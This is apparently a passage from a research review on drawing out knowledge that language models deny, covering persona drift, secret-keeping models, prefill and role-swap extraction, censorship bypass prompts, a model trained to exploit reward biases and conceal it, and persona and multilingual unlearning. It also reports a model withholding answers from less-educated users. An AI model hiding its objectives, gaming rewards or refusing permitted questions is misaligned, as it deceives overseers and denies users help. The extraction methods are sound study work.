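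To see how easily a model leaves this character, Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts that pair a harmful question with an instruction to play somebody who would answer it. The models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of them, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the questions alone. The researchers could reduce this by preventing the activations from moving too far from the Assistant. With h for the activations at one layer, v for the axis and τ for a chosen minimum, the rule is

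h′ = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

The rule leaves the activations unchanged if they extend at least as far as τ along the axis, and otherwise adds enough to bring them up to τ. Applying it at several layers cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of general ability. A model can also drift without being told to play a role. In simulated conversations about emotional troubles or the nature of AI, the activations moved steadily away from the Assistant, but they stayed close to it in conversations about coding.

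Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. But they measured identity and harmful behaviour, not whether a model gives facts that the Assistant denies. The difference matters because, as the example of the economist from São Paulo shows, a model that has moved away from the Assistant may be more likely to reveal what it knows, but it is also more likely to make things up.

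### Models trained to keep a secret

For a cleaner test, experimenters need a model that certainly has a fact and has certainly learned to deny it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made three families of such models:

- **User Gender.** They trained Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions that users asked about themselves, with answers that always suited a woman or, in another version, always a man. Further examples taught it to deny knowing the user's gender. No example stated the gender, so the model had to infer it.
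- **Secret Side Constraint.** They gave Llama 3.3 70B prompts that combined an ordinary request with a second instruction in code, such as to reply in Polish. The model learned from 43,000 examples to follow both and never to reveal the coded one.
- **Taboo.** They trained Gemma 2 9B on 300 rounds of a guessing game in which it gave hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") without ever saying it. The word itself appeared nowhere in the training data.

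On a task that required the secret, the trained models did about as well as the original models did when the prompt included it, which confirmed that each trained model used its secret. A denial from one of these models is therefore false, and researchers can seldom be so certain about a denial from a commercial chatbot.

The experimenters then tried various ways to make the model reveal the secret. In one, they supplied a conversation in which the Assistant declines to tell but invites the user to guess, then began the user's reply and let the model finish it. The model had been trained to keep the secret in the Assistant's lines, so it might still reveal it in the user's. In another, they began the Assistant's answer so that the secret was the natural next word. A smaller model read each result and tried to name the secret, with one guess for the gender or the word and five for the coded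 instruction.

Both techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time with the gender and the coded instruction. Guessing would get the gender right half the time, so that result is less impressive than the same figure for an instruction of several words. Both techniques largely failed with the secret word.

Having the models write the user's turn drew out their secrets, as expected if denial is tied to the Assistant persona. But starting the Assistant's answer for it worked about as well, even though the Assistant was still the one speaking. A simpler explanation is that training taught the models to open with a denial and did little to prevent disclosure once an answer had started differently. A defender of the persona account could reply that an Assistant who has begun to tell a secret is already a different sort of Assistant. Marks and colleagues argue similarly about answers that open by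 agreeing to a harmful request. But if every successful prompt counts as a change of character, the account can no longer be used to predict which prompts will succeed.

The Taboo models behaved differently because, according to Cywiński and colleagues, training had strongly suppressed the particular English word. Both techniques succeeded notably more often when the experimenters also asked for the word in another language. When suppression covers only some wordings in this way, changing the speaker makes little difference, but changing the language avoids the suppression. The failures in English did not show that the models lacked the knowledge, since the same models were giving good hints about the word.

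Several cruder methods achieved little in any of the families: adding random noise to the activations, choosing each token more randomly, and filling the prompt with examples of assistants giving away other secrets. These results suggest that trained secrecy is not so fragile that any disturbance breaks it.

All of the secrets came from one short round of training. The researchers warn that secrets acquired in longer, more complicated training might be harder to extract.

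### Censored models and the "Unbiased AI"

Casademunt and colleagues chose Chinese models because the developers had their own reasons for training censorship into them. The 90 test questions cover 12 subjects, including Tibet, Falun Gong and the Great Leap Forward, and the researchers used ten more to tune their methods. When selecting questions, they scored a refusal halfway between a false answer and a true one. This favoured questions that drew falsehoods over those the model always refused, so the experiments mostly concern false statements.

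The answers were scored against a list of more than 1,500 facts. GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, answered each question 20 times, and a fact went on the list if it appeared in at least three of those answers and a different model confirmed it.

One of the two most effective prompts replaced the chat layout with a transcript in which a censored Chinese AI evades the question, followed by a comment that a more objective system would have answered differently. The prompt ended with the label "Unbiased AI", and the model continued the text from there. The other prompt kept the chat layout but put 16 questions about common misconceptions before the political one, each with a correct answer that the same model had given earlier. The table shows the share of listed facts that each model got right more often than it contradicted over ten answers.

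| Model | Direct question | "Unbiased AI" | 16 truthful examples | User's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 85.1% | 85.9% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26.5% | 60.9% | 49.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% | not tested |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% | not tested |

The "Unbiased AI" text produced much longer answers than the other prompts that supplied the start of the model's answer. Longer answers have room for more facts but also for more errors, so length can't explain the fall in falsehoods. The share of individual answers that contradicted at least one fact fell from 36.6% to 16.9% in Qwen3-32B and from 37.6% to 5.6% in DeepSeek-R1. Some answers still included official claims, but often as examples of what the censored AI would say. The prompt contained none of the facts, so these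 answers are good evidence that the facts were in the models.

Writing the user's turn had exposed two of the three kinds of planted secret, but here it made the answers worse. Qwen3-32B's average score for accuracy and completeness fell from 42.8 to 37.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. The transcripts suggest this happened because the user's turn contained little information. Qwen3-32B usually finished the user's sentence and then wrote the Assistant's reply, which was as censored as before. The smaller Qwen model tended to stop almost at once.

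The persona account can also explain the difference between the two studies. People know their own gender, so a model writing the user's lines should tend to mention it. Somebody who asks a chatbot about events in Xinjiang presumably doesn't know the answer, so a faithful portrayal of that person need not include it. Changing the speaker should therefore help only if the new speaker would know the fact and be willing to say it. However, this explanation came after the result, and nobody has tested it by giving the user a profession, such as historian of modern China.

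Honesty training worked best for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. In the training conversations, the user asks whether the previous answer was honest and the Assistant replies truthfully. This training raised the share of the facts that the model gave over ten answers from 26% to 73%. In single answers, the share rose from 14% to 52%, but the proportion of answers that contradicted at least one fact fell only from 45% to 37%.

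### Judging an answer that another model supposedly wrote

The same study tested whether the Qwen models could recognise their own falsehoods. In one version, the researchers showed a model one of its earlier answers, said it came from a different model, and asked whether it was accurate. In the other, they continued the original conversation and asked the Assistant whether its last response contained anything inaccurate or biased. The scores below average the share of false answers a model identified and the share of true answers it accepted, so guessing would give 50%.

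| Judge | Told that another model wrote the answer | Asked about its own last answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 86.3% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 83.2% | 34.4% |

GPT-4.1 mini, which has no such censorship, scored 91.8% and 96.3% on the two models' answers. The censored models' scores were not much lower when the answers were presented as someone else's. When asked about its own answers, the smaller model did worse than chance, reporting errors in 52% of its true answers and only 21% of its false ones.

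This doesn't fit the simplest form of persona-bound denial, in which one character withholds the fact and another gives it, because the Assistant was speaking in both versions. The main difference was whose answer it was judging. Training may have taught the Assistant to give and defend certain answers without teaching it to accept them from others. But the two requests also differed in wording and layout, and judging is easier than answering. A model could recognise an official statement by its tone without being able to supply the facts the statement leaves out.

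### A different character or a disrupted habit

The main alternative to the persona explanation is that any sufficiently unusual prompt disrupts the model's tendency to withhold facts, whichever character is speaking. Casademunt and colleagues found that unrelated chat in the prompt also made Qwen3-32B notably more honest, so they attribute most of the benefit of the 16 truthful examples to filling the prompt. Training on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers with no particular emphasis on honesty, also helped. The Assistant remained the speaker in both cases.

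Disruption can't be the whole explanation either. Random noise in the activations helped so little that the researchers left it out of their main comparison. Qwen3-32B was less honest with more than 16 examples than with 16, although a longer prompt is even further from an ordinary question. The strongest evidence is that Qwen did not become more honest after training on a second version of Alpaca, which had the same instructions but new answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, another Chinese model. If any retraining weakened the censorship, both versions should have made Qwen more honest. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the original answers may have introduced non-Chinese values, which in persona terms would mean that the training altered the Assistant. Alternatively, DeepSeek's answers may have been closer to what Qwen would have written anyway, and so changed its weights less.

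Another result suggests that naming a new character is not enough. The best system prompt the researchers found for the smaller Qwen model, which told it to be a neutral encyclopedia, raised its accuracy score only from 17 to 20 and increased its refusals from 18% to 35%. The "Unbiased AI" text, which replaced the chat layout as well as the speaker, raised the score to 35. Either the change of layout accounted for much of this improvement, or the system prompt had failed to produce a new character. Lu and colleagues found that chat models often take on a role only partly, for instance by offering legal advice as a lawyer while still introducing themselves as a language model.

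To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the speaker and the layout independently. The label "Unbiased AI" is unsuitable because it also indicates what kind of answer to write. The Pangolin experiment suggests that researchers could instead train a model on documents about two invented assistants, one that follows Chinese censorship rules and one that does not. The documents would omit the censored facts. Researchers could then ask the model the same questions in the chat layout and in plain text, changing only the assistant's name.

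As a hypothetical example, the model might give 45% of the facts in the chat layout under the censored assistant's name. If only the character matters, the other name might raise this to 70% in either layout. If only disruption matters, plain text would raise it to 70% under either name. Both could matter, and the experiment would then show how much each contributes. It would also need questions about invented events, to see whether the franker assistant gives more true answers or just more answers, and a nonsense name, to see whether any unfamiliar name has the same effect.

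The Assistant Axis offers another approach, since Lu and colleagues and Casademunt and colleagues both worked with Qwen3-32B. An experimenter could give the model the 16 examples while applying the rule that keeps its activations close to the Assistant. If the model still produced the facts, it would not have needed to leave the Assistant character to do so. If it didn't produce them, the result would be less informative, because the rule might also interfere with the model's answers in other ways. The method would not suit the "Unbiased AI" text, because an unbiased AI is itself a kind of assistant, so a model could adopt that character without moving far along the axis.

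### Training a truthful character

Researchers can also train a new character instead of using a prompt to bring one out. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained one whose only task is to review what the Assistant has just written. They put the training into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software switches off while the Assistant answers and switches on for the review, so the reviewer can't affect the answer. Each review explains what, if anything, was wrong and ends with a pass or fail verdict.

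The training examples were built from tasks that models carried out under two system prompts, one neutral and one encouraging a particular fault, such as flattering the user. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, received both prompts and both answers. It then wrote reviews in the first person, as though explaining an answer it had written itself.

They tested the method on a version of Llama-3.3-70B from an auditing exercise Anthropic designed. The model had learned to exploit a set of invented biases in the system that scored its answers, for instance by mentioning countries' populations when they were irrelevant. It had also learned never to admit this. Half of the test answers exploited a bias.

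| Reviewer | Biased answers detected | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model, without the new character | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The trained model, with the new character | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The percentages alone don't prove that the reviewer drew on hidden knowledge, because training might have made it better at noticing odd details in an answer. The written reviews are stronger evidence because they often identified the specific bias, and none of the biases had appeared in the reviewer's training data. The reviewer could also name several of them when the researchers gave it an empty conversation and asked about its habits. For example, it said that it tended to ask users for tips when writing in German, which an outsider could hardly have guessed.

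Such training risks creating reports as well as revealing knowledge. Claude wrote the reviews as an outside observer, so if it attributed a motive to a model that had none, the training would teach the new character to confess to things that had not happened. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge this and tried to measure how much their reviewer relied on clues that any reader could see. They trained one Gemma model to review its own answers and another copy to review answers by Qwen. In the test, they swapped the system prompts so that a prompt encouraging a fault appeared with an answer written without that encouragement, and vice versa.

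The swap lowered Gemma's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points when it was judging Qwen's answers, about which it could have no inside knowledge, and by 9.2 points when it was judging its own. The researchers attribute 4.5 points of the larger loss to visible clues and the remaining 4.7 to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning. This split assumes that Gemma relied on visible clues equally in both cases, and the researchers describe the result as approximate.

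The phrase "its own reasoning" can also mislead, because in the most accurate version of the method, the adapter is on while the model rereads the whole conversation. The reviewer therefore works from newly calculated activations rather than those that produced the answer. When Dietz and colleagues kept the original activations, average accuracy fell to between 85% and 87%. The experiment shows that the model's weights contained information about its biases and that a trained character could state it. It is weaker evidence that the character can report how the model reached a particular answer.

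The method did badly on made-up statistics unless the training included examples of them. The researchers suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, so a truthful character would have nothing to report. Some of the reviewer's statements also can't be checked from the text. Given the empty conversation, it wrote that its scoring system had severely punished any mention of flaws in its training, and that it had developed a hidden objective to avoid the subject. This resembles the real training against confession, but the model could have made up plausible details.

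Researchers can check what the character says about the outside world. Casademunt and colleagues rewrote the reviews in their best honesty training data from this project as ordinary answers by the Assistant. This training made Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking much more informative, and the checklist shows that the model was supplying correct facts, not just confessing more readily.

### Trying to remove a character

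If another character reveals information that the Assistant withholds, a developer might try to remove that character from the model. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as inaccessible if the model hardly expresses it under any prompt that asks for it, on any question where it could appear. Experimenters can test only a sample of these prompts and questions, so they can show that a persona is still accessible but can't fully establish that it isn't.

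The study covers six models and five personas: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. One experiment tested whether unlearning a persona's answers also removes the persona. The researchers took impolite answers that Llama-3.1-8B had written and briefly trained the model to forget them with NPO, which lowers the probability of unwanted text less and less strongly as training continues. They then measured how much of an original answer the model could still reproduce, and had another model judge how impolite its new answers were.

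The measure of reproduction fell from 0.219 to 0.042, but the score for having forgotten the persona, which runs from 0 to 100, rose only from 5.3 to 8.5. The model had largely stopped repeating the old insults and was producing new ones. Other methods scored higher for forgetting but had mostly destroyed the model's ability to write. Gradient ascent scored 73.7, but only 19 of its 250 answers were coherent enough to judge. RMU's score of 75.0 was based on only three answers.

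This was after only 30 training steps. In the main comparison, which used longer training, NPO scored 49.0 for the impolite persona in the same model and 99.5 for the sycophantic one, with good answers in both cases. For the hallucinating persona it scored 8.8, below the unedited model's 13.1. Suppressing a persona's answers can therefore remove the persona, but not reliably.

Li and colleagues propose a method, PACE, that works on activations instead. The model answers the same questions in the unwanted persona and in an opposite one, such as impolite and respectful. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a persona direction. Training then minimises

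max(0, s_t − s_c + m) + λ · (1 − cos(h_t, h_c))

s_t measures how far the activations extend along the persona direction when the prompt requests the unwanted persona, and s_c is the same measure for the opposite persona in the original model. The first term pushes s_t below s_c by a margin m. In the second term, h_t and h_c are the remaining parts of the two sets of activations, and the cosine measures how closely their directions match. This term gives the model a sensible way to answer without the persona, and λ sets its weight.

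PACE raised the forgetting score for the impolite persona in Llama-3.1-8B from 3.7 to 100 and improved the quality of the answers, but the average on tests of general ability fell from about 69 to 64. Other personas remained partly accessible. When an automated attacker made five attempts per question, the score for the hallucinating persona dropped from 90.5 to 70.5. The researchers also note that making a persona inaccessible is different from erasing knowledge about it, since the edited model may still be able to describe the persona. Likewise, if a developer used PACE to remove the "Unbiased AI" from Qwen, the facts about Liu Xiaobo could remain in the weights, and some other character could state them.

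*From Facts to Personas*, by Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), describes an attempt to remove a role's knowledge along with its style. The researchers trained models to play 15 characters and then to forget two of them. In an ordinary model made up of several small expert networks, the characters shared the same experts, and forgetting two characters damaged the rest. One method cut the other 13 characters' knowledge score from 7.8 to 5.0 out of 10. When the researchers first trained the experts to specialise in different characters, the same method left that score almost unchanged, at 7.9, while the score for the two forgotten characters fell to 0.2.

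That last figure is suspiciously low. The original Llama model, before any training on these characters, scored 7.4 when it played the same two. One of them is Alvy Singer, the New York comedian in the film *Annie Hall*. After unlearning with another method, the model was asked about New York while playing Singer and called the city "nothing" and "a joke". A model with no knowledge of Singer would probably still answer sensibly about New York, so the score may reflect damage to the model's ability to play a role more than the loss of facts. It also covers only answers in Singer's own voice. To find out whether the model still has the facts, an evaluator would need to ask about him while the model is speaking as the Assistant or as some other character.

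## Characters that claim ignorance while the model's knowledge shows

Researchers can also run the comparison in reverse, by asking a model to play somebody who doesn't know a fact that the model gives freely. Only the prompt changes and the weights stay the same, so any denial can't come from a loss of knowledge. The experiments then test whether the rest of the character's behaviour matches the denial.

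### Survey respondents who have never heard of the product

Some researchers and companies use language models in place of survey respondents. The prompt describes a person, and the model fills in the questionnaire as that person. If the person is supposed to know nothing about a product, the model's own knowledge of it should not affect the answers. This is hard to check because a rating has no correct answer, and the model also generates the person's claim not to know the product.

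In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by pairing each real item with an invented name that looks similar and seems to belong to the same category. For example, they paired psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, with "Psyllyer humb". The simulated respondent rates both on a scale of 1 to 7. Its general habits and the associations of the name's sound should affect both ratings alike, so a consistent difference suggests that the model is using knowledge of the real item.

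The real items were obscure but documented supplements, skincare ingredients, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations. The researchers labelled each one favourable or unfavourable according to the documented facts about it. They generated 1,158 candidate twins and threw out 697 because at least one of the models in the study claimed to recognise the name. This left enough twins for 88 favourable and 90 unfavourable items, which they tested on five commercial models from OpenAI and Google.

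In the main condition, the prompt described a poorly informed person and added that this person had never heard of the item. In a separate check, the researchers asked the respondents directly whether they knew 24 real items. The two models used for this check gave 96 answers each and never claimed to know an item. Yet under the same instruction, the five models rated favourable real items 0.324 points above their twins on average, with a 95% interval of 0.243 to 0.407. Every model showed the difference, and 72 of the 88 items scored higher than their twins.

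The result doesn't depend on that added sentence. When the researchers left it out and counted only the ratings from respondents who denied knowing the item, the difference was 0.391 if they asked about knowledge before the rating and 0.467 if they asked afterwards. Both differences are still modest compared with what the models can do when they are free to use their knowledge. When the question came after the rating, poorly informed respondents rated the favourable real items 3.89 on average and the twins 3.37, while a simulated expert rated the real items 5.51.

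For unfavourable items the average difference was 0.077, which is compatible with zero, but it combined two opposite effects. The models rated real household chemicals and food additives 0.359 points below their twins when the rating question asked fairly directly about the documented problem. They rated real brands and civic organisations, where the question didn't do this, 0.438 points above their twins. Apparently, a company with a bad record still seems a better choice than a made-up one. Lee and colleagues grouped the subjects this way only after seeing the near-zero average, so the pattern needs a new test.

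To separate the effect of recognising an item from the effect of knowing facts about it, they combine the two differences. With d₊ for the favourable items and d₋ for the unfavourable ones,

F = (d₊ + d₋) / 2 and S = (d₊ − d₋) / 2

F is half the sum of d₊ and d₋. It is meant to capture familiarity, which should move both kinds of item in the same direction. S is half the difference, d₊ − d₋, and is meant to capture content, which should move them in opposite directions. For household chemicals, d₊ was +0.285 and d₋ was −0.565, which gives an F of −0.140 and an S of +0.425, so content had the larger effect. For brands, familiarity had the larger effect, with F at +0.568 and S at −0.063.

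The split assumes that good facts raise a rating as much as bad facts lower it, and the results for household chemicals give some reason to doubt this. Taken literally, the negative F means that merely recognising a chemical made it seem less safe. But the figures would be the same if recognition had no effect and a documented hazard lowered the rating about twice as much as a good record raised it.

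The larger doubt concerns the twins, which were imperfectly matched to the real items. On the full set of candidates, the number of tokens in a name helped to distinguish real from invented slightly more than the researchers had aimed for. The names also carried hints. Without any persona, the models rated the twins of favourable items 0.791 points above the twins of unfavourable ones, although none of the twins exist. A person who had never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to "Psyllyer humb", because "husk" sounds like part of a plant. Lee and colleagues had no human respondents for comparison, so some of the 0.324 may reflect reasonable guesses from the names.

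### Forecasters told to forget

Questions about events before and after a model's knowledge cutoff allow a better comparison between feigned and real ignorance. The model's training text ends at the cutoff, so the model has no information about how later events turned out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments. About 200 had outcomes that were known before every model's cutoff, and the rest had outcomes that came after all the cutoffs. They instructed the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, which was earlier than every outcome.

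The models answered each question with a probability p, and the researchers scored it as (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the instruction had fully worked, the models would have scored equally well on both sets of questions, but it closed 48% of the gap.

Human forecasters scored almost the same on both sets of questions (0.232 and 0.243), so the later questions were probably not much harder. A comparison between two models also suggests that knowledge of the outcomes improved the scores. DeepSeek-V3.2's training text ran to January 2025, and GPT-5.1's stopped in September 2024. On questions about the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better). GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions about events after both models' training text ended.

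The models' written reasoning gave little sign of this. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of explanations contained no reference to anything after the date in the prompt, but these models had a larger remaining gap than the others. An evaluator who read the explanations would have concluded that the models were following the instruction.

How well a model feigns ignorance also depends on how directly the question asks for the forbidden fact. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told three models to answer as if their knowledge stopped at an earlier date, and counted a success when the answer changed accordingly. The models succeeded about 82.5% of the time when the question asked for the later fact itself, but only 19.2% of the time when the fact just affected the answer. For example, a model pretending to know nothing after 2018 should say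 that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020. Answering 2021 would show that it knows about the pandemic, which the question doesn't mention. Two reasoning models did better on these indirect questions, succeeding roughly 70% and 50% of the time.

### Historical and fictional characters

Leaks are easier to recognise when the character is well known, because readers can tell what someone like Shakespeare could not have known. In *CHARM* (2026), Han, Park and colleagues had six models play historical characters and asked whether they knew certain people from later times or other stories. For example, they asked Shakespeare whether he knew Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in the series *The Queen's Gambit*. In a separate conversation, they gave the model, again as Shakespeare, a multiple-choice question about who taught her chess, and one of the five options was that he couldn't answer. The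 researchers were looking for cases where the model denied knowing her but then chose the right teacher, a custodian at her orphanage. To check for lucky guesses, they asked the model the same question while it was playing Harmon.

| Model | Questions about people the character denied knowing | True answer chosen anyway | Also correct when playing the other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 643 | 519 | 510 |
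| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 669 | 388 | 388 |
| GPT-4o | 588 | 60 | 47 |

Luck can't explain these numbers for the two newer models, because they also got more than 95% of the leaked answers right without any role. GPT-4o also seldom chose the option of not answering, but it mostly picked false answers and chose the true one about half as often as random guessing would. It may have avoided the true answer because the character shouldn't know it, or picked whichever answer suited the character best. The follow-up check covered only the 60 true answers, so it can't show which explanation is right.

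The format probably encouraged leaks, because it showed the model the true answer and the prompt asked for both the correct answer and the one the character would give. The newer models seldom slipped when the clash was more obvious. For example, a historical character should decline to answer when asked what they do when their smartphone battery dies. On such questions, GPT-5.5 denied knowing the modern thing and then failed to decline in only 4.5% of cases, and Gemini in 6.8%, compared with 65% for GPT-4o.

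Models also leak knowledge when they aren't given answer options. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had models play 100 people who died between 1890 and 1993 and asked them about American presidents. A model playing Marie Curie said she didn't know who the 46th president was, offered to ask her husband, then said he had told her it was Joe Biden. Llama-3.1-8B claimed ignorance on only 18.7% of the questions about events after the character's death, and in 60% of those replies it also gave an answer. A stricter prompt that supplied the year of death and told the model to compare dates reduced that share to 4.7%.

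Playing a character also made the models worse at facts. Llama's answers about whether a work of art came out in a given year were 85% accurate normally, but only 38.6% accurate in character. The weights were the same in both cases, so a character's wrong answers, like its denials, are a poor guide to the model's knowledge. Bai and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled what the right behaviour is, since some users may want a Marie Curie who can discuss current politics.

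### Denials that depend on who is asking

The Assistant can produce similar denials when the prompt describes the user and gives the model no role to play. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) put a one-line description of the user before factual questions whose answers don't depend on who asks. Asked which boat builder invented the hovercraft, a model correctly named Christopher Cockerell. When the user was described as a professional swimmer from Colombia, it replied that it had no relevant knowledge about the inventor. When a user described as an orthodontist asked which river flows through the Iron Gate gorge, the model took the user's job as its own and said that its knowledge was focused on dentistry.

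The researchers sorted 2,000 such pairs of answers by the type of error. In 868 the model claimed to lack knowledge, though it had answered the same question without the description, and in 229 it openly withheld the answer because of what it assumed about the user's intentions. These figures don't measure how common the problem is, because the sample contained only questions on which one answer was right and the other wrong. The categories could also overlap, and one researcher assigned them with the help of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

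Overall accuracy better indicates how often this happens. Claude 3 Sonnet, the oldest Claude model in the study, answered 87.6% of one set of trivia questions correctly without a description and 60.0% with a randomly chosen one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.8% and 92.3%. The effect therefore seems much weaker in better models, at least on easy questions. On biomedical research questions, the newer model's accuracy still fell from 53.2% to 44.1%, even though a system prompt instructed it to answer objectively.

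In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara found that Claude 3 Opus withheld answers from some users that it gave to others. They gave three models multiple-choice questions together with short biographies of the user. Claude 3 Opus left almost 11% unanswered when the user had little education and was not a native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In one reply it said the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", though it answered the same question correctly for other users. GPT-4 almost never declined to answer, whoever the user was. The researchers suggest that training on human ratings may have discouraged Claude from answering people it might mislead, but they didn't test this.

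Changing the speaker might not expose this kind of denial, because the Assistant answers in both cases and what it claims not to know depends on the user. An evaluator would also have to vary the description of the user.

### How much a denial can tell an evaluator

A denial is evidence of ignorance only if a model that lacks the fact would give it more often than one that knows it. When the prompt describes an ignorant character, both may give it almost every time, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from it. In ordinary use nobody tells the Assistant that it has never heard of a subject, but post-training could have taught it to behave as if someone had. The experiments with described characters show that a model can deny knowledge it has, but they don't measure how many of the Assistant's actual denials arise this way.

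Ratings, forecasts and indirect questions are more informative, because knowledge affected them even when the character denied having it. Even if these tests reveal no knowledge, that is only weak evidence that the knowledge has been removed. Han and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with GPT-4o, this time asking whether the character knew the person and then asking the factual question in the same conversation. The share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 10.4% to 80.6%, perhaps only because it was staying consistent with the denial it had just written. Asking first whether a model knows a subject may therefore suppress the leak that the next question is meant to detect. Asking the two questions in separate conversations avoids this.

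Other prompts reduce leaks too. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee et al., 2024) tested models playing characters from novels at a particular moment in the story by asking them about later events. GPT-4o kept to what the character could know in 46% of its answers, even though the prompt told it not to mention the future. The figure rose to 94.5% when the researchers first had the model work out when each event took place and added a warning if the event lay in the character's future.

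Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, got a smaller improvement on indirect questions about later events by having GPT-4o restate its supposed cutoff before answering, which raised its success rate from 50.5% to 64.6%. Asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, possibly because the model recalled the later events while reasoning. How much the same model leaks can therefore depend on one sentence in the prompt, so an evaluator looking for hidden knowledge should try wordings that encourage leaks as well as those that prevent them.

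## The same fact asked in other languages and scripts

If a model denies knowing a fact in English but gives it when asked in Spanish, its weights still encode that fact. The translation might have helped for two main reasons. First, some of the weights that the model uses to answer may be specific to a language or script, so unlearning with English text can leave the Spanish ones working. Second, if post-training contained much more English than Swahili, the Assistant may be a weaker or somewhat different character in Swahili and less consistent in its denials.

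If changing the language recovers facts because of how they are stored, it should recover even facts that no character has a motive to withhold, and the language used for unlearning should affect which other languages still recover them. If it works by changing which character is speaking, the effect should be largest for subjects the Assistant has learned to avoid, in languages where the Assistant is weakest.

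### Facts learned in one language and asked in another

A model can reveal a fact in a second language only if it could already express the fact in that language, and often it can't. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU's questions about fictitious authors into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the facts in one language at a time and tested it in all five. Before any unlearning, the model taught in English scored 93 out of 100 in English but only 14 in Chinese, 11 in German, 15 in Russian and 10 in Turkish.

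Much of the difficulty was in writing the answer in another language, so the low scores don't mean that the model had failed to connect the German questions with what it had learned. When the researchers asked in German but requested an answer in English, the score rose by 61 points. For Chinese questions, it rose by 29. Skow and colleagues found the same pattern in three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B). Teaching the facts in one language raised the probability of the correct answer in that language by 0.82 on average. The gain was 0.47 when only the question was in another language and 0.09 when both the question and the answer were.

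An evaluator who doesn't check whether the model could answer in a language before unlearning can mistake inability for forgetting. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) applied four unlearning methods to Llama-3.2-3B, then asked it in seven languages other than English about the authors it was meant to forget. Only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) were close enough to the correct answer to count as leaks. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

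Changing the language appears not to recover the fact here, but the comparison leaves out the model's scores in those languages before unlearning, which may already have been low. In the tests by Skow and colleagues, the same Llama model gained only 0.03 in probability when both question and answer were in a new language. The leak measure can also miss a correct answer in different words or a different script, because it counts words shared with a reference answer.

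### Unlearning in one language and testing in the rest

Residual access avoids this problem because it accounts for how well the model did in each language before unlearning. Skow and colleagues measured it across 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of them in languages with little available text. They taught the facts to separate copies of each of the three models, one copy for each of 27 languages, which gave 81 models. They then applied three unlearning methods to each, producing 243 unlearned versions. Another 44 came from Tiny Aya models that had learned the facts in three languages, for a total of 287.

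Unlearning methods are hard to compare fairly because stopping early leaves more of the fact in every language, while continuing too long may leave the model unable to write. The researchers therefore saved each model at regular intervals during unlearning and used the first version that had lost at least 95% of its original advantage over the reference in the language of unlearning. This put every method at a similar level of forgetting in that language, so the researchers could compare how far the forgetting had spread to other languages.

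The methods were RMU, which scrambles the activations; SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO; and GradDiff, gradient ascent with a retain set. In the table, removal is 100% minus residual access.

| Measure | RMU | SimNPO | GradDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal in the source language | 100.2% | 97.2% | 99.7% |
| Removal with only the question in another language | 91.1% | 91.0% | 96.4% |
| Removal with question and answer in another language | 63.5% | 81.8% | 110.5% |
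| Other languages with at least 90% removal | 18.0% | 30.0% | 71.1% |
| Access left in the worst language | 75.4% | 49.2% | 26.2% |

RMU appears to remove all of the advantage in the language used for unlearning. In the other languages, it removed less than two-thirds on average, and in the worst one about three-quarters remained. GradDiff's average removal of 110.5% is also misleading, because it combines languages where GradDiff pushed the correct answer below the reference with others where more than a quarter of the advantage remained.

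Translating only the question had a much smaller effect than translating both the question and the answer. This may be partly because the researchers fed the answer into the model to measure its probability. Unlike a translated answer, an answer in the source language contains words that resemble the text used for unlearning, and these can trigger the trained disruption even when the question is in another language.

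The facts sometimes remained most accessible in widely spoken languages. For RMU, Skow and colleagues identified the language with the most remaining access in each of 70 models, counting only languages in which the model had clearly learned the facts. It was Russian in 27 models and English in 10. For SimNPO, it varied more from model to model and included Kannada and the Kenyan language Kamba.

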